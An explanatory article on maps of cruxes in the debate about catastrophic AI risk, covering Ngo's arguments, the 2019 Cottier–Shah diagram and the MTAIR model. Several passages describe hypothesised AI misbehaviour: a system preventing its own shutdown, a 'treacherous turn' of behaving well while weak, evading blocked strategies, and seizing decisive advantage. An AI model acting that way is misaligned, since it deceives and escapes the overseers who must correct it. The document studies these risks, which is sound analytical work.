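# Maps of the hypotheses and cruxes in the debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI

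## What a map of cruxes is and which dispute it maps

A map of cruxes is a diagram or probability model that breaks a disputed conclusion into the claims it rests on and shows how those claims relate to one another. In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the disputed conclusion is that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Well-informed people put the probability anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to well over ten per cent. A map is meant to help two people with different estimates find the particular claim they disagree about.

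### The basic argument

Most versions of the case for worry have four steps in common.

1. People build AI systems that can plan and act in the world at least as well as humans, and probably much better.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. People fail to notice the fault in time, or notice it and fail to correct it.
4. The systems end up with so much power that nobody can undo the result.

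Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a person can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one of them. The wording also doesn't specify why people might fail to correct a system. The system might improve too fast, it might hide its goals, or the economy might have come to depend on it. Evidence against one of these explanations may not weaken the others.

### Why the debate was hard to follow

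By 2019 several such stories were circulating, and their supporters often treated them as a single argument. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Richard Ngo (2019) wrote that he had been struck at a conference by how much the attendees' reasons for thinking AI safety important varied. He counted at least six arguments. He thought a person could believe any one of them without the others, though he granted that they overlapped and that his division of them was subjective.

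In the oldest argument, which Ngo traced to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, all four steps happen fast. A superintelligent system maximises a goal that leaves out most of what humans value, quickly makes itself more intelligent, and stops anyone from switching it off. A narrower argument, concerning only the step about goals, is that even a developer who knew exactly what to ask for would not know how to build a system that tries to do it. Paul Christiano's argument changes the step about correction. In his version, AI systems become the dominant economic actors, companies and countries that slow down to align them lose to competitors, and the systems' decisions grow too complex for people to judge.

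Ngo's other three arguments don't depend on AI having unintended goals. The first is that perhaps no human is safe with absolute power, so an AI faithful to a decent person's values could still lead to a terrible outcome. The second is that people might use obedient AI to invent weapons or to make a dictatorship permanent. The third is that AI will have so large an effect on the world that trying to steer it is worthwhile, whatever the details turn out to be.

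In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Tom Adamczewski traced how the reasons for concern had changed. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had assumed that AI would probably become superintelligent in a sudden jump, and Adamczewski showed how much of the argument depended on that assumption. With a jump, a single system can get far enough ahead to dominate all others. People get no chance to learn by trial and error, and a system can behave well while it is weak and turn against them once it is strong, without a less capable system having exposed the deception first. Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept the concern about AI systems' goals without assuming a jump. Other writers relied on neither, and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski found these newer arguments less detailed than the old one, and the harms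 in the last group were rarely existential.

So critics and defenders could easily end up discussing different arguments. Evidence that technologies improve gradually is a serious objection to *Superintelligence* but hardly any objection to Christiano, who made a different argument and himself disputed the sudden jump. Adamczewski asked people in the field to say which argument had persuaded them, partly to avoid harmful misunderstandings with sceptics. The misunderstanding has persisted. The forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden leap in capability) describes the same mismatch over the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reviewers thought the book's argument required a leap, since people could otherwise adjust the systems as they went along, but Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that alignment fails even if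 progress is gradual.

Ngo thought that the existence of six arguments for one conclusion was weak evidence against their quality, because a field that keeps its conclusion while changing its reasons may be rationalising. He also gave a counterexample, which he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared deliberate use, accidents, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and their general concern would have been sound even though their reasons differed. In a comment on the post, an early participant in the field objected that many of the supposedly new arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly. The number of arguments also depends on how one draws the connections between them. Ngo later came to see the arguments about maximisers, goals and economic competition, together with the strongest form of the argument from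 large effects, as aspects of one "second species" argument, that humans would no longer be the most intelligent species on the planet.

Outside criticism did little to sort this out. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, argued for measured scepticism from inside the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI risk. A response to the talk, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, complained that the field had no good critics because prominent machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun found the arguments so plainly wrong that they saw no point in engaging with them. Its writer claimed to have a good mental map of the arguments and the usual objections, and wanted it written down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) still described the scholarly evaluation of such objections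 as largely unexplored, and restated three popular ones as explicit premises and conclusions.

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah addressed one gap by diagramming the reasons a person might have for favouring one of these arguments over another. The much larger Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) later built on their diagram.

### The vocabulary of the maps

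Bensinger, Arnold and gjm define a crux for a belief as another belief that, if someone changed their mind about it, would also change their mind a lot about the first. For example, their cruxes for "it's raining" include that the speaker can see and feel the water falling, and that the speaker is not dreaming. Most cruxes are dull, so a useful map shows the ones that people dispute. Being a crux is also a matter of degree, and cruxes differ between people, since a claim that would overturn one person's view may not change another's.

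A node in a map stands for one claim or one quantity, such as the year some kind of AI arrives. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the estimate for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, an arrow from a falling barometer to a storm is correct because the barometer helps predict the storm, even though it does not cause it.

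To put numbers on an arrow one needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of U given C, written P(U|C), is the probability a person would assign to U on the supposition that C is true. If U is the catastrophe and C some related claim, the overall estimate has to satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C).

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a worried person who puts the risk at 25 per cent and gives a certain event a 20 per cent chance of happening. The person's estimate of the risk would fall to 6.2 per cent if the event happened and rise to 29.7 per cent if it did not. These estimates are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 plus 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. People's first guesses often fail this check, and the failure can be instructive. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the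 world* describes an imaginary expert who starts with a probability of 10 per cent and revises it to 13 per cent after thinking through one related claim in this way.

A Bayesian network extends the calculation to many nodes. The arrows must not form a loop, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of answers at the nodes that point to it. Once the tables are full, a computer can work out the probability of any node, or recalculate the whole network after somebody changes an entry. But the tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no claim that depends on two others needs four entries, and one that depends on five others needs thirty-two. Few experts would fill in that many entries for every node. The ban on loops is also a problem, because an alarming accident may slow AI development and slower development may prevent the next accident. A modeller has to split such a loop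 into separate nodes for successive dates.

### Finding the crux between two people

The simplest network is a chain. Suppose two people, A and B, agree to combine the last two steps of the basic argument, leaving three steps: people build the AI, it has unintended goals, and nobody corrects it before the harm is irreversible. Each number below is the probability of a step given that the steps to its left have happened, so multiplying the three numbers in a row gives the probability of catastrophe. The last three rows show how B's estimate changes when B adopts one of A's numbers and keeps the other two.

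| | AI is built | Unintended goals | No correction in time | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| B, with A's number for building | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0135 |
| B, with A's number for goals | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| B, with A's number for correction | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.016 |

A's estimate is fifteen times B's. The difference in their numbers for goals accounts for a factor of ten, and the other two differences together account for a factor of only one and a half. Swapping the other way has the same effect, and A's estimate drops from 0.18 to 0.018 with B's number for goals. Unintended goals are therefore the crux between these two people. If B fully accepted A's number for whether anyone will build the AI, B's estimate would rise only from 0.012 to 0.0135.

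A still has more to learn about correction than about goals. If A became certain that people would fail to correct a system with unintended goals, A's estimate would rise from 0.18 to 0.45. Certainty that the AI would have unintended goals would raise it only to 0.36. Ruling out either step would reduce the estimate to zero. A researcher who wanted to inform A should therefore study correction, while a mediator between A and B should study goals.

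Rosenberg and colleagues measure these two things separately. Value of information is how much the answer to a question would, on average, change one person's belief. Value of discrimination is about how much the answer would change the distance between two people's beliefs. A question can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose A and B both think an international treaty is as likely as not, and that it would halve the risk. Learning whether the treaty will happen would change both their estimates considerably, but A's would still be fifteen times as high as B's. Conversely, if A is sure that a claim is true and B is equally sure that it is false, the claim may explain their entire disagreement, yet neither expects to learn anything by investigating it.

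### When the numbers are not the problem

The swap worked because A and B had accepted the same chain. Suppose instead that B accepts all three of A's numbers but thinks the chain omits a step, in which an AI that nobody can correct must still overcome humanity physically. If B gives that step a probability of 0.1, B's estimate is 0.018, a tenth of A's. Comparing the values in the original table would not reveal this disagreement, because it is about the structure of the chain. The chain can also omit a whole route to catastrophe. Ngo's argument from misuse does not depend on unintended goals, so a person who takes it seriously will think the chain understates the risk, whatever numbers go into it.

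Treating an argument as a chain also means assuming that every step is necessary, so the conclusion can never be more probable than the least probable step. Many beliefs do not work this way. Someone may hold a view because of five considerations, none of them decisive, and be more confident in the view than in any one of the five. That person has no good answer when asked for a crux, because giving up any single consideration would change little.

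Two people may not even divide the subject into the same concepts. *The promise of conditional forecasting* gives the example of Arjun and Bernice, who are considering two questions about how governments would handle two crises. Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so the questions are nearly the same to him. Bernice judges each crisis separately and needs both questions. The paper proposes that each person fill in the other's tree of questions and that they start the discussion from the places where this feels wrong.

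Sometimes the parties disagree about where to begin. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) discusses an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that reverses the usual order by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking how humanity might be saved. Some critics reject the exercise before any numbers come up, and a table of probabilities cannot record their objections. *Why They Disagree* (2025) broke the reasoning of public debaters into premises and found that the root disagreements between the investor Marc Andreessen and Yudkowsky were whether the arguments for existential risk have any testable content and whether those arguments are self-contradictory.

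### The kinds of map

Some maps, like Cottier and Shah's diagram, show only which claims support which. MTAIR set out to turn such a diagram into a quantitative model. Fault trees start from the catastrophe and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Joseph Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six steps with a probability for each. Forecasters build conditional trees, which *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes as simplified Bayesian networks made of informative forecasting questions. Surveys and interviews supply the information for all of these and sometimes serve as maps themselves.

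## The 2019 diagram of alignment hypotheses

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published their diagram in August 2019 in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. They hoped it would help researchers find and discuss their disagreements more productively. By "alignment" they meant getting an AI system to reliably do, or at least try to do, what its overseer intends, though they acknowledged that the meaning varies across the diagram.

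### Boxes and arrows

Some boxes hold hypotheses phrased as questions, such as "Agentive AGI?". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Cottier and Shah define as a system that at least matches any human at almost every economically relevant cognitive task. The other boxes hold arguments, scenarios and research approaches that the answers to these questions favour or disfavour. One scenario is that AI systems outcompete humans economically, and one approach is to use feedback loops to correct course.

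Arrows marked Yes, No or Defer lead from a hypothesis to whatever that answer supports. "Defer" is for people who think the question is not yet clear enough to answer. For example, some researchers think agents are so poorly understood that nobody should take a position on whether AGI will be one. Cottier and Shah wrote their reasoning beside some of the arrows and told readers not to follow an arrow if they disagreed with it.

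They also warned that the arrows represent flows of evidence, not logical implications. For instance, they thought that an AI system able to improve itself was the most likely cause of explosive growth after AGI, so someone who expects such a system has a reason to expect explosive growth. But that person could still predict gradual growth without contradiction, perhaps because they expect a shortage of computer chips to hold the system back.

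### The fifteen hypotheses

The text that accompanies the diagram explains fifteen hypotheses, sorted here by subject.

| Subject | Hypothesis | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Agentive AGI | Is a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent the best model of the first AGI? |
| | Incentive for agentive AGI | Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other superintelligent systems? |
| | Modularity over integration | With equal resources, is a collection of separate modules more competent than one integrated system? |
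| | Current AI R&D extrapolates to AI services | Will AI continue to lack broad abilities and lasting goals of its own, even as it automates AI research? |
| | Incidental agentive AGI | Will agents develop as a by-product of something that people or AI systems build? |
| | Convergent rationality | Does an AI system with enough capacity come to act as a rational agent? |
| | Mesa-optimisation | Will optimisation processes produce powerful optimisers in their turn? |
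| Sudden jumps | Discontinuity to AGI | Will capabilities jump on the way to the first agentive AGI? |
| | Recursive self-improvement | Is a system that improves itself more likely than automated research spread across many systems? |
| | Discontinuity from AGI | Will capabilities jump after agentive AGI? |
| Machine learning | ML scales to AGI | Can present machine-learning techniques reach general human level without fundamental changes? |
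| Difficulty of alignment | Deep insights needed | Does building an aligned AI require a much deeper understanding of intelligence? |
| | Broad basin for corrigibility | If an AI tries to help its overseer, do errors in its alignment tend to get corrected? |
| Form of failure | Inconspicuous failure | Will a catastrophic failure be overwhelmingly hard to recognise or anticipate? |
| | Creeping failure | Could small problems add up to a catastrophe as AI gradually gains influence? |

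Nearly half of these concern agency. The main alternative to an agent is what the researcher Eric Drexler calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that are together superintelligent, though none is an agent with its own long-term goals. People might still build agents deliberately, because agents are more efficient or easier for humans to think about, or because some people want to build something human-like. But Cottier and Shah note that agents might be so risky or difficult to build that people settle for services, even if services are less efficient.

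They cite mixed evidence on whether modules beat an integrated system. Modules gain from specialisation but have trouble sharing information, and it takes effort to get one module to serve another's purposes, as it does to get an employee to serve an employer's. Humans can learn almost anything, yet they specialise so heavily that hardly anyone is self-sufficient. This seems to favour modules, although the limited size of the brain may fully explain it. In favour of integration, systems that learn a task from end to end had recently done well, and the human mind seems more integrated than modular.

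Agents might also appear without anyone intending to build them. Natural selection optimised for reproductive fitness and produced humans, who are themselves optimisers but often pursue pleasure at the expense of fitness. Machine learning might do something similar. A broader suggestion, which the researcher David Krueger had recently named "convergent rationality", is that any sufficiently capable system ends up reasoning like an agent. Cottier and Shah found this idea common in the field but poorly worked out. It was unclear whether the claim was about a theoretical property of intelligent systems or only about how humans describe them.

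Cottier and Shah divided the old question of whether AI will advance in a sudden jump into two, at the point where AI reaches human level. Before that point, a jump would most likely come from a new algorithm, a change of architecture or a large increase in resources. After it, the most likely cause is an AI system doing its own research. Published work had rarely separated the two questions, and Ben Garfinkel had pointed out to them that the distinction can matter. For example, a person might expect decades of gradual progress up to human level and an explosion afterwards. Cottier and Shah thought this subject had attracted more debate than any other in the diagram. The view that there would be a jump had apparently lost a good deal of support in the few years before 2019, but they couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined the debate.

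Whether machine learning scales to AGI matters because much safety research uses present-day systems. The people doing this research admit that much of it may turn out to be irrelevant if AGI needs a different paradigm, but they argue that the chance of its being relevant is large enough to justify the work. People who do foundational research instead may disagree with each other about whether machine learning will scale. Some may doubt that it will, while others may think that it will but that nobody can align the result without deeper insight.

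The comments in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* are most detailed on corrigibility. A corrigible AI tries to help its overseer, improves its own understanding of what the overseer wants, and makes sure that any subsystems it creates are aligned too. Small errors in its alignment would then tend to shrink. Supporters agree that the idea is still vague, but they disagree about how much theory it needs. At one extreme, people would run experiments and fix mistakes as they found them, which assumes that no sudden jump cuts short the time for trial and error. At the other, the approach needs a new mathematical theory of preferences before anyone can trust it.

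### One dispute followed through the diagram

A researcher who answers yes to "Agentive AGI?" expects a system that pursues its goal by any means still open to it. When its makers block one harmful strategy, it moves to the nearest one they overlooked. It may also have a reason to behave well only while it is weak, which the field calls a treacherous turn. Such a system would give little warning of failure, so the researcher will probably also answer yes to "Inconspicuous failure?". Good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence that the system is aligned, and the researcher wants something close to a mathematical proof, which the diagram calls near proof-level assurance. Cottier and Shah associate this view most with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's research organisation.

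The researcher who answers no expects something more like Drexler's services. These can fail too, but people have a better chance of noticing and repairing the failures as they occur, and a single mistake in alignment is no longer fatal. This researcher can accept a more relaxed approach, in which people use feedback to correct course. Cottier and Shah regarded agency as a strong crux between the two approaches, but thought the debate could not advance much until people had clarified what "agency" and "goal-directed" mean. "Goal-directed" had no formal definition, so they could only characterise it as behaviour that carries over to new circumstances and acquires power and resources.

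Other hypotheses complicate both positions. Someone who expects agents may also believe that corrigibility has a broad basin and that no jump is coming, which would leave time for trial and error and reduce the need for proof. Someone who thinks nobody will choose to build agents still has to consider whether agents will emerge from training. Someone who expects no agents at all has a reason to worry less about hidden failure, but a world without agents could still suffer a creeping failure, much like the one in Christiano's argument. In such a failure, people see the problems, but at each step the economic benefit of using more AI outweighs them, until everyone depends on a system that may collapse suddenly or drift away from human values.

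### What the authors chose to include

Cottier and Shah reconstructed afterwards the rule they had used to choose ideas for the diagram. An idea had to be closely connected to the problem of AI systems optimising against humans, and someone had to have explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. Within that area, they preferred subjects that had come up in recent discussions but had not been clarified. They did not claim to have covered the whole field or every reason for and against each idea.

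They also left out premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, and gave four examples:

- orthogonality, the claim that a system of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal;
- complexity of value, the claim that no short and simple formula captures what humans care about;
- Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a powerful optimiser with an imperfect measure of value to find exactly those cases where the measure is wrong;
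- the assumption that people will use AI in settings where a failure could be catastrophic.

Leaving these out makes sense in a map of cruxes, but it means the diagram describes a dispute among people who already take the problem seriously. It has no box for a sceptic who rejects orthogonality, or who thinks that a very intelligent system would understand what people meant and act on it. The plausibility test has a similar effect, because it excludes ideas that other people believe and the authors did not. They could have corrected some of this through outside comments, since the people who gave feedback on drafts included Drexler, Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, whose views differed considerably.

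### Missing cruxes and missing arrows

One commenter observed that the diagram covered only accidents, and left out both misuse of AI and the ways AI could worsen other dangers, such as nuclear war. The commenter thought the narrow scope reasonable but wanted the authors to state it more plainly. One author replied that the choice partly reflected personal interest, and that the literature on misuse and structural risks was probably too small to map this way. The commenter agreed that this literature was smaller, and suggested that one cause was the habit of writing about "AI risk" while discussing only accidents.

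The same commenter's more damaging objection, which applies even if accidents are the only concern, was that the diagram has no box for how careful AI developers will be. Shah held a distinctive opinion on this. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he thought developers would fix safety problems properly, because human extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. The commenter had the impression that many people at MIRI expected developers to patch over the problems instead. Others argue that a company would suffer only a small part of the harm from extinction and so will take too little care. The question directly affects the dispute about agency, because even if it is technically possible to correct an AI system's mistakes as they appear, the approach works only if developers actually do so. The author who replied accepted that developers' care was a real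 crux.

The commenter also asked about timelines, meaning how soon AGI will arrive. A researcher who expects it soon may work on existing machine-learning systems because a new theory would take too long, whatever they think of the theory's merits. The authors replied in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* that they had not set out to account for timelines or to advise people on what to work on.

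Another reader asked about the arrow from agentive AGI to the box about humans being economically outcompeted. The reader had expected it to go to "target loading fails", the box for failing to make an AI pursue the goal its makers intended. The author who answered was no longer certain of the original reason. The author's best reconstruction was that AI systems that compete with humans are in some sense optimising against them, and that goal-directedness makes this worse. The author said an arrow to "target loading fails" might make sense too, but the connection was not strong enough to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget".

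That answer affects how one should read the whole diagram. If the authors omitted weak connections for lack of space, a reader can't tell whether a missing arrow means they thought two boxes were unrelated or ran out of room. In October 2021 a third commenter found several such gaps. No arrow leads from "ML scales to AGI" to the box for many powerful AIs, although the connection seemed obvious to the commenter. There is also no arrow from AI services to the approach based on feedback, although having plenty of useful tools ought to make correction easier. The commenter also thought that creeping and inconspicuous failure overlapped strongly, yet their boxes are far apart.

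This commenter had begun to rebuild the diagram in software for belief networks, to put numbers in it. Gaps are harder to ignore there, because a modeller who leaves an arrow out of a Bayesian network assumes that the two nodes are related only through the nodes that connect them. Cottier and Shah had made their diagram in Google Drawings, where a missing arrow doesn't imply that assumption.

### Other maps without numbers

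Later maps arranged the subject differently. Aird (2020), in *Crucial questions for longtermists*, gathered questions that might change the strategy of people who give priority to the long-term future, including questions on which they disagreed and questions that some of them seemed not to have noticed. The collection is a nested list rather than a diagram, with broad questions divided into narrower ones. Several entries on AI match Cottier and Shah's boxes, including whether AGI will consist of agents or services and whether there will be a jump before or after human level. Others fill the gaps that the commenters found. They include timelines, whether people will handle AI safety adequately without special intervention, and whether clearer evidence of danger would lead to better behaviour.

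Aird described the 2019 diagram as an example of the same kind of work "zoomed in" on one topic. A wider list that places each question under a single heading cannot show that the question also bears on other headings. Aird suggested drawing the connections as a visual map, collecting experts' beliefs, and building formal models that let readers enter their own answers.

AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* is a spreadsheet that matches up claims by different writers, so that a reader can see when two terms refer to roughly the same idea. The matches are only approximate, partly because a step in one writer's argument may correspond to an item in another's list of research problems. Paul Christiano's tree, from a talk on alignment, instead starts from the goal of making AI go well and divides it into tasks, such as making systems competent, making them aligned, and coping with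 their effects on society. Two people can accept all of such a tree and still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

A map of tasks may also fail to explain why the tasks matter. *Resources for AI Alignment Cartography* (2020) begins with this complaint. Its author had read about alignment for years and could recognise most of the arguments, but got little practical advice from them. Research agendas usually explained why their problems were tractable, but seldom why they were critical or preferable to other groups' problems. Cottier and Shah's diagram does better here because its arrows connect each research approach to hypotheses that would justify it.

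### What the arrows leave open

A map without numbers can show which other claims bear on a given belief, and it can expose a gap in somebody's reasoning, as happened in the comments on the 2019 diagram. It does not show how much each connection matters. Suppose two people both accept an arrow from agentive AGI to inconspicuous failure. The first puts the probability of such a failure at 0.9 if the first AGI is an agent and 0.2 if it is not. The second puts it at 0.5 and 0.4. If new evidence persuades both to raise their probability of agentive AGI from 0.2 to 0.8, the first person's estimate of inconspicuous failure rises from 0.34 to 0.76, while the second person's rises only from 0.42 to 0.48.

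| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Person with 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Person with 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Two people could agree on every arrow in the diagram without discovering that agency is a crux for one of them and nearly irrelevant to the other.

The problem grows when several arrows lead to the same box. Someone who accepts three considerations in favour of near proof-level assurance and two against it can't find the answer by counting arrows, because one consideration may outweigh all the rest, or the three in favour may be the same consideration in different words. A modeller has to decide how the inputs combine and how strongly they depend on each other, which MTAIR set out to do.

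## How the MTAIR model was built and how to read it

MTAIR began at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a large laboratory affiliated with the US federal government, under the title "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?". APL paid for a year of its own staff's work, and researchers from elsewhere volunteered. Aryeh Englander of APL led the project with David Manheim, a policy researcher, and Daniel Eth of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Ben Cottier, who had drawn the 2019 diagram with Rohin Shah, also joined the team, and Shah gave feedback from outside the team.

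According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, APL declined to fund a second year, and the fund gave Manheim $80,000 so the group could continue. Eth was a guest manager at the fund in that round and did not vote on the grant. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up the grant, trusted Manheim's judgment but found the project "quite high-level and vague", and he was wary of funding such a large team with a loose plan. His best guess was that the grant would give some promising researchers time to think about AI risk.

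### The two parts of the plan

The team planned first to draw a qualitative map of the hypotheses and cruxes, using published work, its members' own understanding and comments from outside researchers. It would then turn the map into a quantitative model, using probabilities from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting people's concepts or estimates. A finished model could give a rough probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, or that a particular approach to safety prevents a catastrophe. In the grant application, Manheim promised a series of posts, a series of elicitations and an interactive probabilistic model.

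The team first published eight posts, beginning in August 2021. The index to them is *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), posted under Manheim's forum name, Davidmanheim. Members wrote up the parts they had worked on, and Eth led the effort to join the parts together. In June 2022 the team summarized the material in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

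### How to read the diagrams

The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing a model as a diagram and running calculations on it. A reader needs to know a few symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Oval or rounded box with a thin outline | Variable node: a hypothesis, a crux or a quantity |
| Rounded box with a bold outline | Module: a smaller model with its own nodes and arrows |
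| Small square | AND, OR or NOT, showing how the nodes that lead to it combine |
| Node with its name in italics | Alias node: a copy of a node whose original is elsewhere |
| Small arrowhead that leads to nothing visible | A connection to a node in another part of the model |

The top-level diagram consists mostly of modules, which keep the model's size manageable. Opening a module reveals another diagram, which may contain more modules. Colours help group related nodes but have no formal meaning.

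The arrows again show inference, and only some of them also represent causes. For example, the team used analogies with human evolution to inform its estimates of how fast AI will improve. Someone who thinks human intelligence emerged through a few small changes to an ape's brain may find a sudden jump in AI more plausible, even though human evolution wouldn't cause that jump.

Analytica sometimes draws a two-headed arrow between modules when the inference runs only one way, because it also uses arrows to show that one module contains an alias from the other. A two-headed arrow therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the two modules influence each other.

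The hardware module is a simple example of how the nodes fit together. Its output is the amount of computation available to a project in a given year, which is the project's budget divided by the cost of computation. The budget starts in 2021 at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to then, and grows. If companies race each other, it rises towards the share of world output that technology firms spend on research. If a government takes up the work, it reaches about 1 per cent of the richest country's output, roughly what the Apollo and Manhattan projects cost. The cost of computation depends on how long the present trend in chips lasts and what follows it. Someone who thinks the output is too high can check which input is responsible.

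### From inputs to catastrophe

The top-level diagram runs roughly from left to right. The inputs on the left are progress in hardware, progress in AI and what it still requires, neuroscience, and whether there is a race. A module beside them covers analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, which inform the estimates of both timing and takeoff.

These lead to the paths to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defined HLMI as machines that can perform, or quickly learn to perform, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform. The machines may do this "individually or collectively", so a large set of specialised services like those Eric Drexler describes would qualify. The team avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "transformative AI" because many people think those terms assume something about what intelligence is or what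 advanced AI will be like. The team treated HLMI as a forerunner of transformative AI, and probably its cause.

The paths output when HLMI arrives and what kind it is. The arrival date determines how much time safety researchers have, a factor that a commenter had noted was missing from the 2019 diagram. The kind of HLMI affects which safety problems researchers have to solve and whether a few actors or many will control the technology.

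The middle of the diagram contains modules for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and for mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. One chain of inference there starts with whether HLMI will be an agent. An agent is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. If doing so is also feasible, a very fast takeoff becomes more likely, and so does a catastrophe. People dispute each of these links separately, and the team wanted the map to show which link they disagree about.

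Modules for safety research run along the top and lead to two ways of preventing misalignment. People might align HLMI in advance, perhaps after more foundational research, which requires choosing the right objective for training (outer alignment) and making sure the trained system adopts it (inner alignment). Or they might correct the system as they go, for instance by building it to be corrigible. This choice is much like the one between proof and feedback in the 2019 diagram.

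The main outputs are at the bottom right. "Catastrophically misaligned HLMI" covers cases in which a single system or a coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to dominate everyone else) and causes an existential catastrophe. "Loss of control" covers gradual failures, including those in which nobody gains such an advantage. Neither heading clearly covers a person deliberately misusing an obedient AI, so the map keeps most of the 2019 diagram's focus on accidents.

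### How the numbers were to work

The team planned to calculate the outputs by Monte Carlo simulation, which uses many random trials instead of an exact calculation. In each trial, the computer draws a value for every input from the range an expert thinks plausible, then follows the arrows to calculate the result. If a catastrophe occurs in 900 of 10,000 trials, its estimated probability is 9 per cent.

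Alias nodes matter when two routes to HLMI share a requirement. Suppose the routes need different software but the same hardware. An expert gives the hardware a probability of 0.6 of being ready by a certain date, and each piece of software an independent probability of 0.5. Each route then has a probability of 0.3. If the routes were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.51. But both routes fail without the hardware, so the correct figure is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.45. To get this result, the simulation must use the same hardware draw for both routes in each trial. An alias node ensures this, whereas a second hardware node would be drawn separately.

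The ANDs and ORs also introduce biases that the team recognised but did not correct. The model's date for HLMI is the earliest date at which any route succeeds. If the estimates for the routes contain independent errors, the earliest estimate is probably too early, because a route is more likely to come first if its error makes it early. Within a route, the last requirement to be met sets the date, so that date is probably too late. The team did not know which bias was larger.

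Users could replace any expert's number with their own, or run the model on a weighted average of several experts' numbers. Averaging the numbers node by node can produce a risk estimate that none of the experts believes. For example, if one expert gives unintended goals a probability of 0.9 and failure to correct them 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, both put the risk at 0.09. Averaging their answers at each node gives 0.5 and 0.5, so the risk comes out at 0.25. Running the model separately for each expert and then averaging the results gives 0.09, and also shows that the two reached the same figure for opposite reasons.

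The team thought the model could be useful even to people who did not trust its final probability. Those people could use it to explore, for instance, how the value of investing in one approach to alignment would change if hardware improved faster than expected.

The team also planned to represent meta-uncertainty, or uncertainty about the estimates themselves. Long-term forecasting may be unreliable in general, the estimates may have been elicited badly, or the map may have the wrong structure. A user who took such doubts seriously could give less weight to all of the model's outputs. The team considered several mathematical ways to express this uncertainty and provisionally chose the simplest, a spread of possible probabilities instead of a single number.

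### Sorting cards before asking for probabilities

The MTAIR team did not think the concepts in AI risk were settled enough for a modeller to show experts the diagram, correct it until they accepted it, and then ask them for a probability at each node. Asking when HLMI will arrive is unhelpful if respondents understand the term differently, or if some reject the concept altogether.

Mesa-optimisation was harder to survey because researchers who worried about it disagreed about what it was, so their answers to "will mesa-optimisers emerge?" would be about different claims. Researchers who did not worry about it might be unable to answer. A survey that counted only the usable answers would then overrepresent those who worried.

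The team began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. Each participant gets a set of cards with terms from AI or AI safety and groups them in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms. An interviewer asks why certain cards belong together and whether other people would agree. The participant can add cards for missing ideas and duplicate a card that belongs in two groups. At the end, the team has the arrangement of the cards and its notes from the conversation.

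The method is attractive because it doesn't force the team's structure on the expert. If one person puts "mesa-optimiser" next to "agent" and another puts it next to "software bug", they may interpret the same question differently, and the interviewer can find this out before asking either for a number. However, the method produces no probabilities. When the team described it in 2021, members had tried it on each other but not yet on outside experts.

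The team acknowledged unsolved problems with using expert judgment, starting with who counts as an expert. For disputes about definitions it is probably people in AI safety, but other nodes need machine-learning researchers, cognitive scientists or evolutionary biologists, and these groups may see the same question differently. The people whose judgment the team most wanted were also the busiest. And an expert may be good at thinking up the right questions without being good at predicting the answers. The team suspected that generalist forecasters might predict better, and was interested in combining the two groups.

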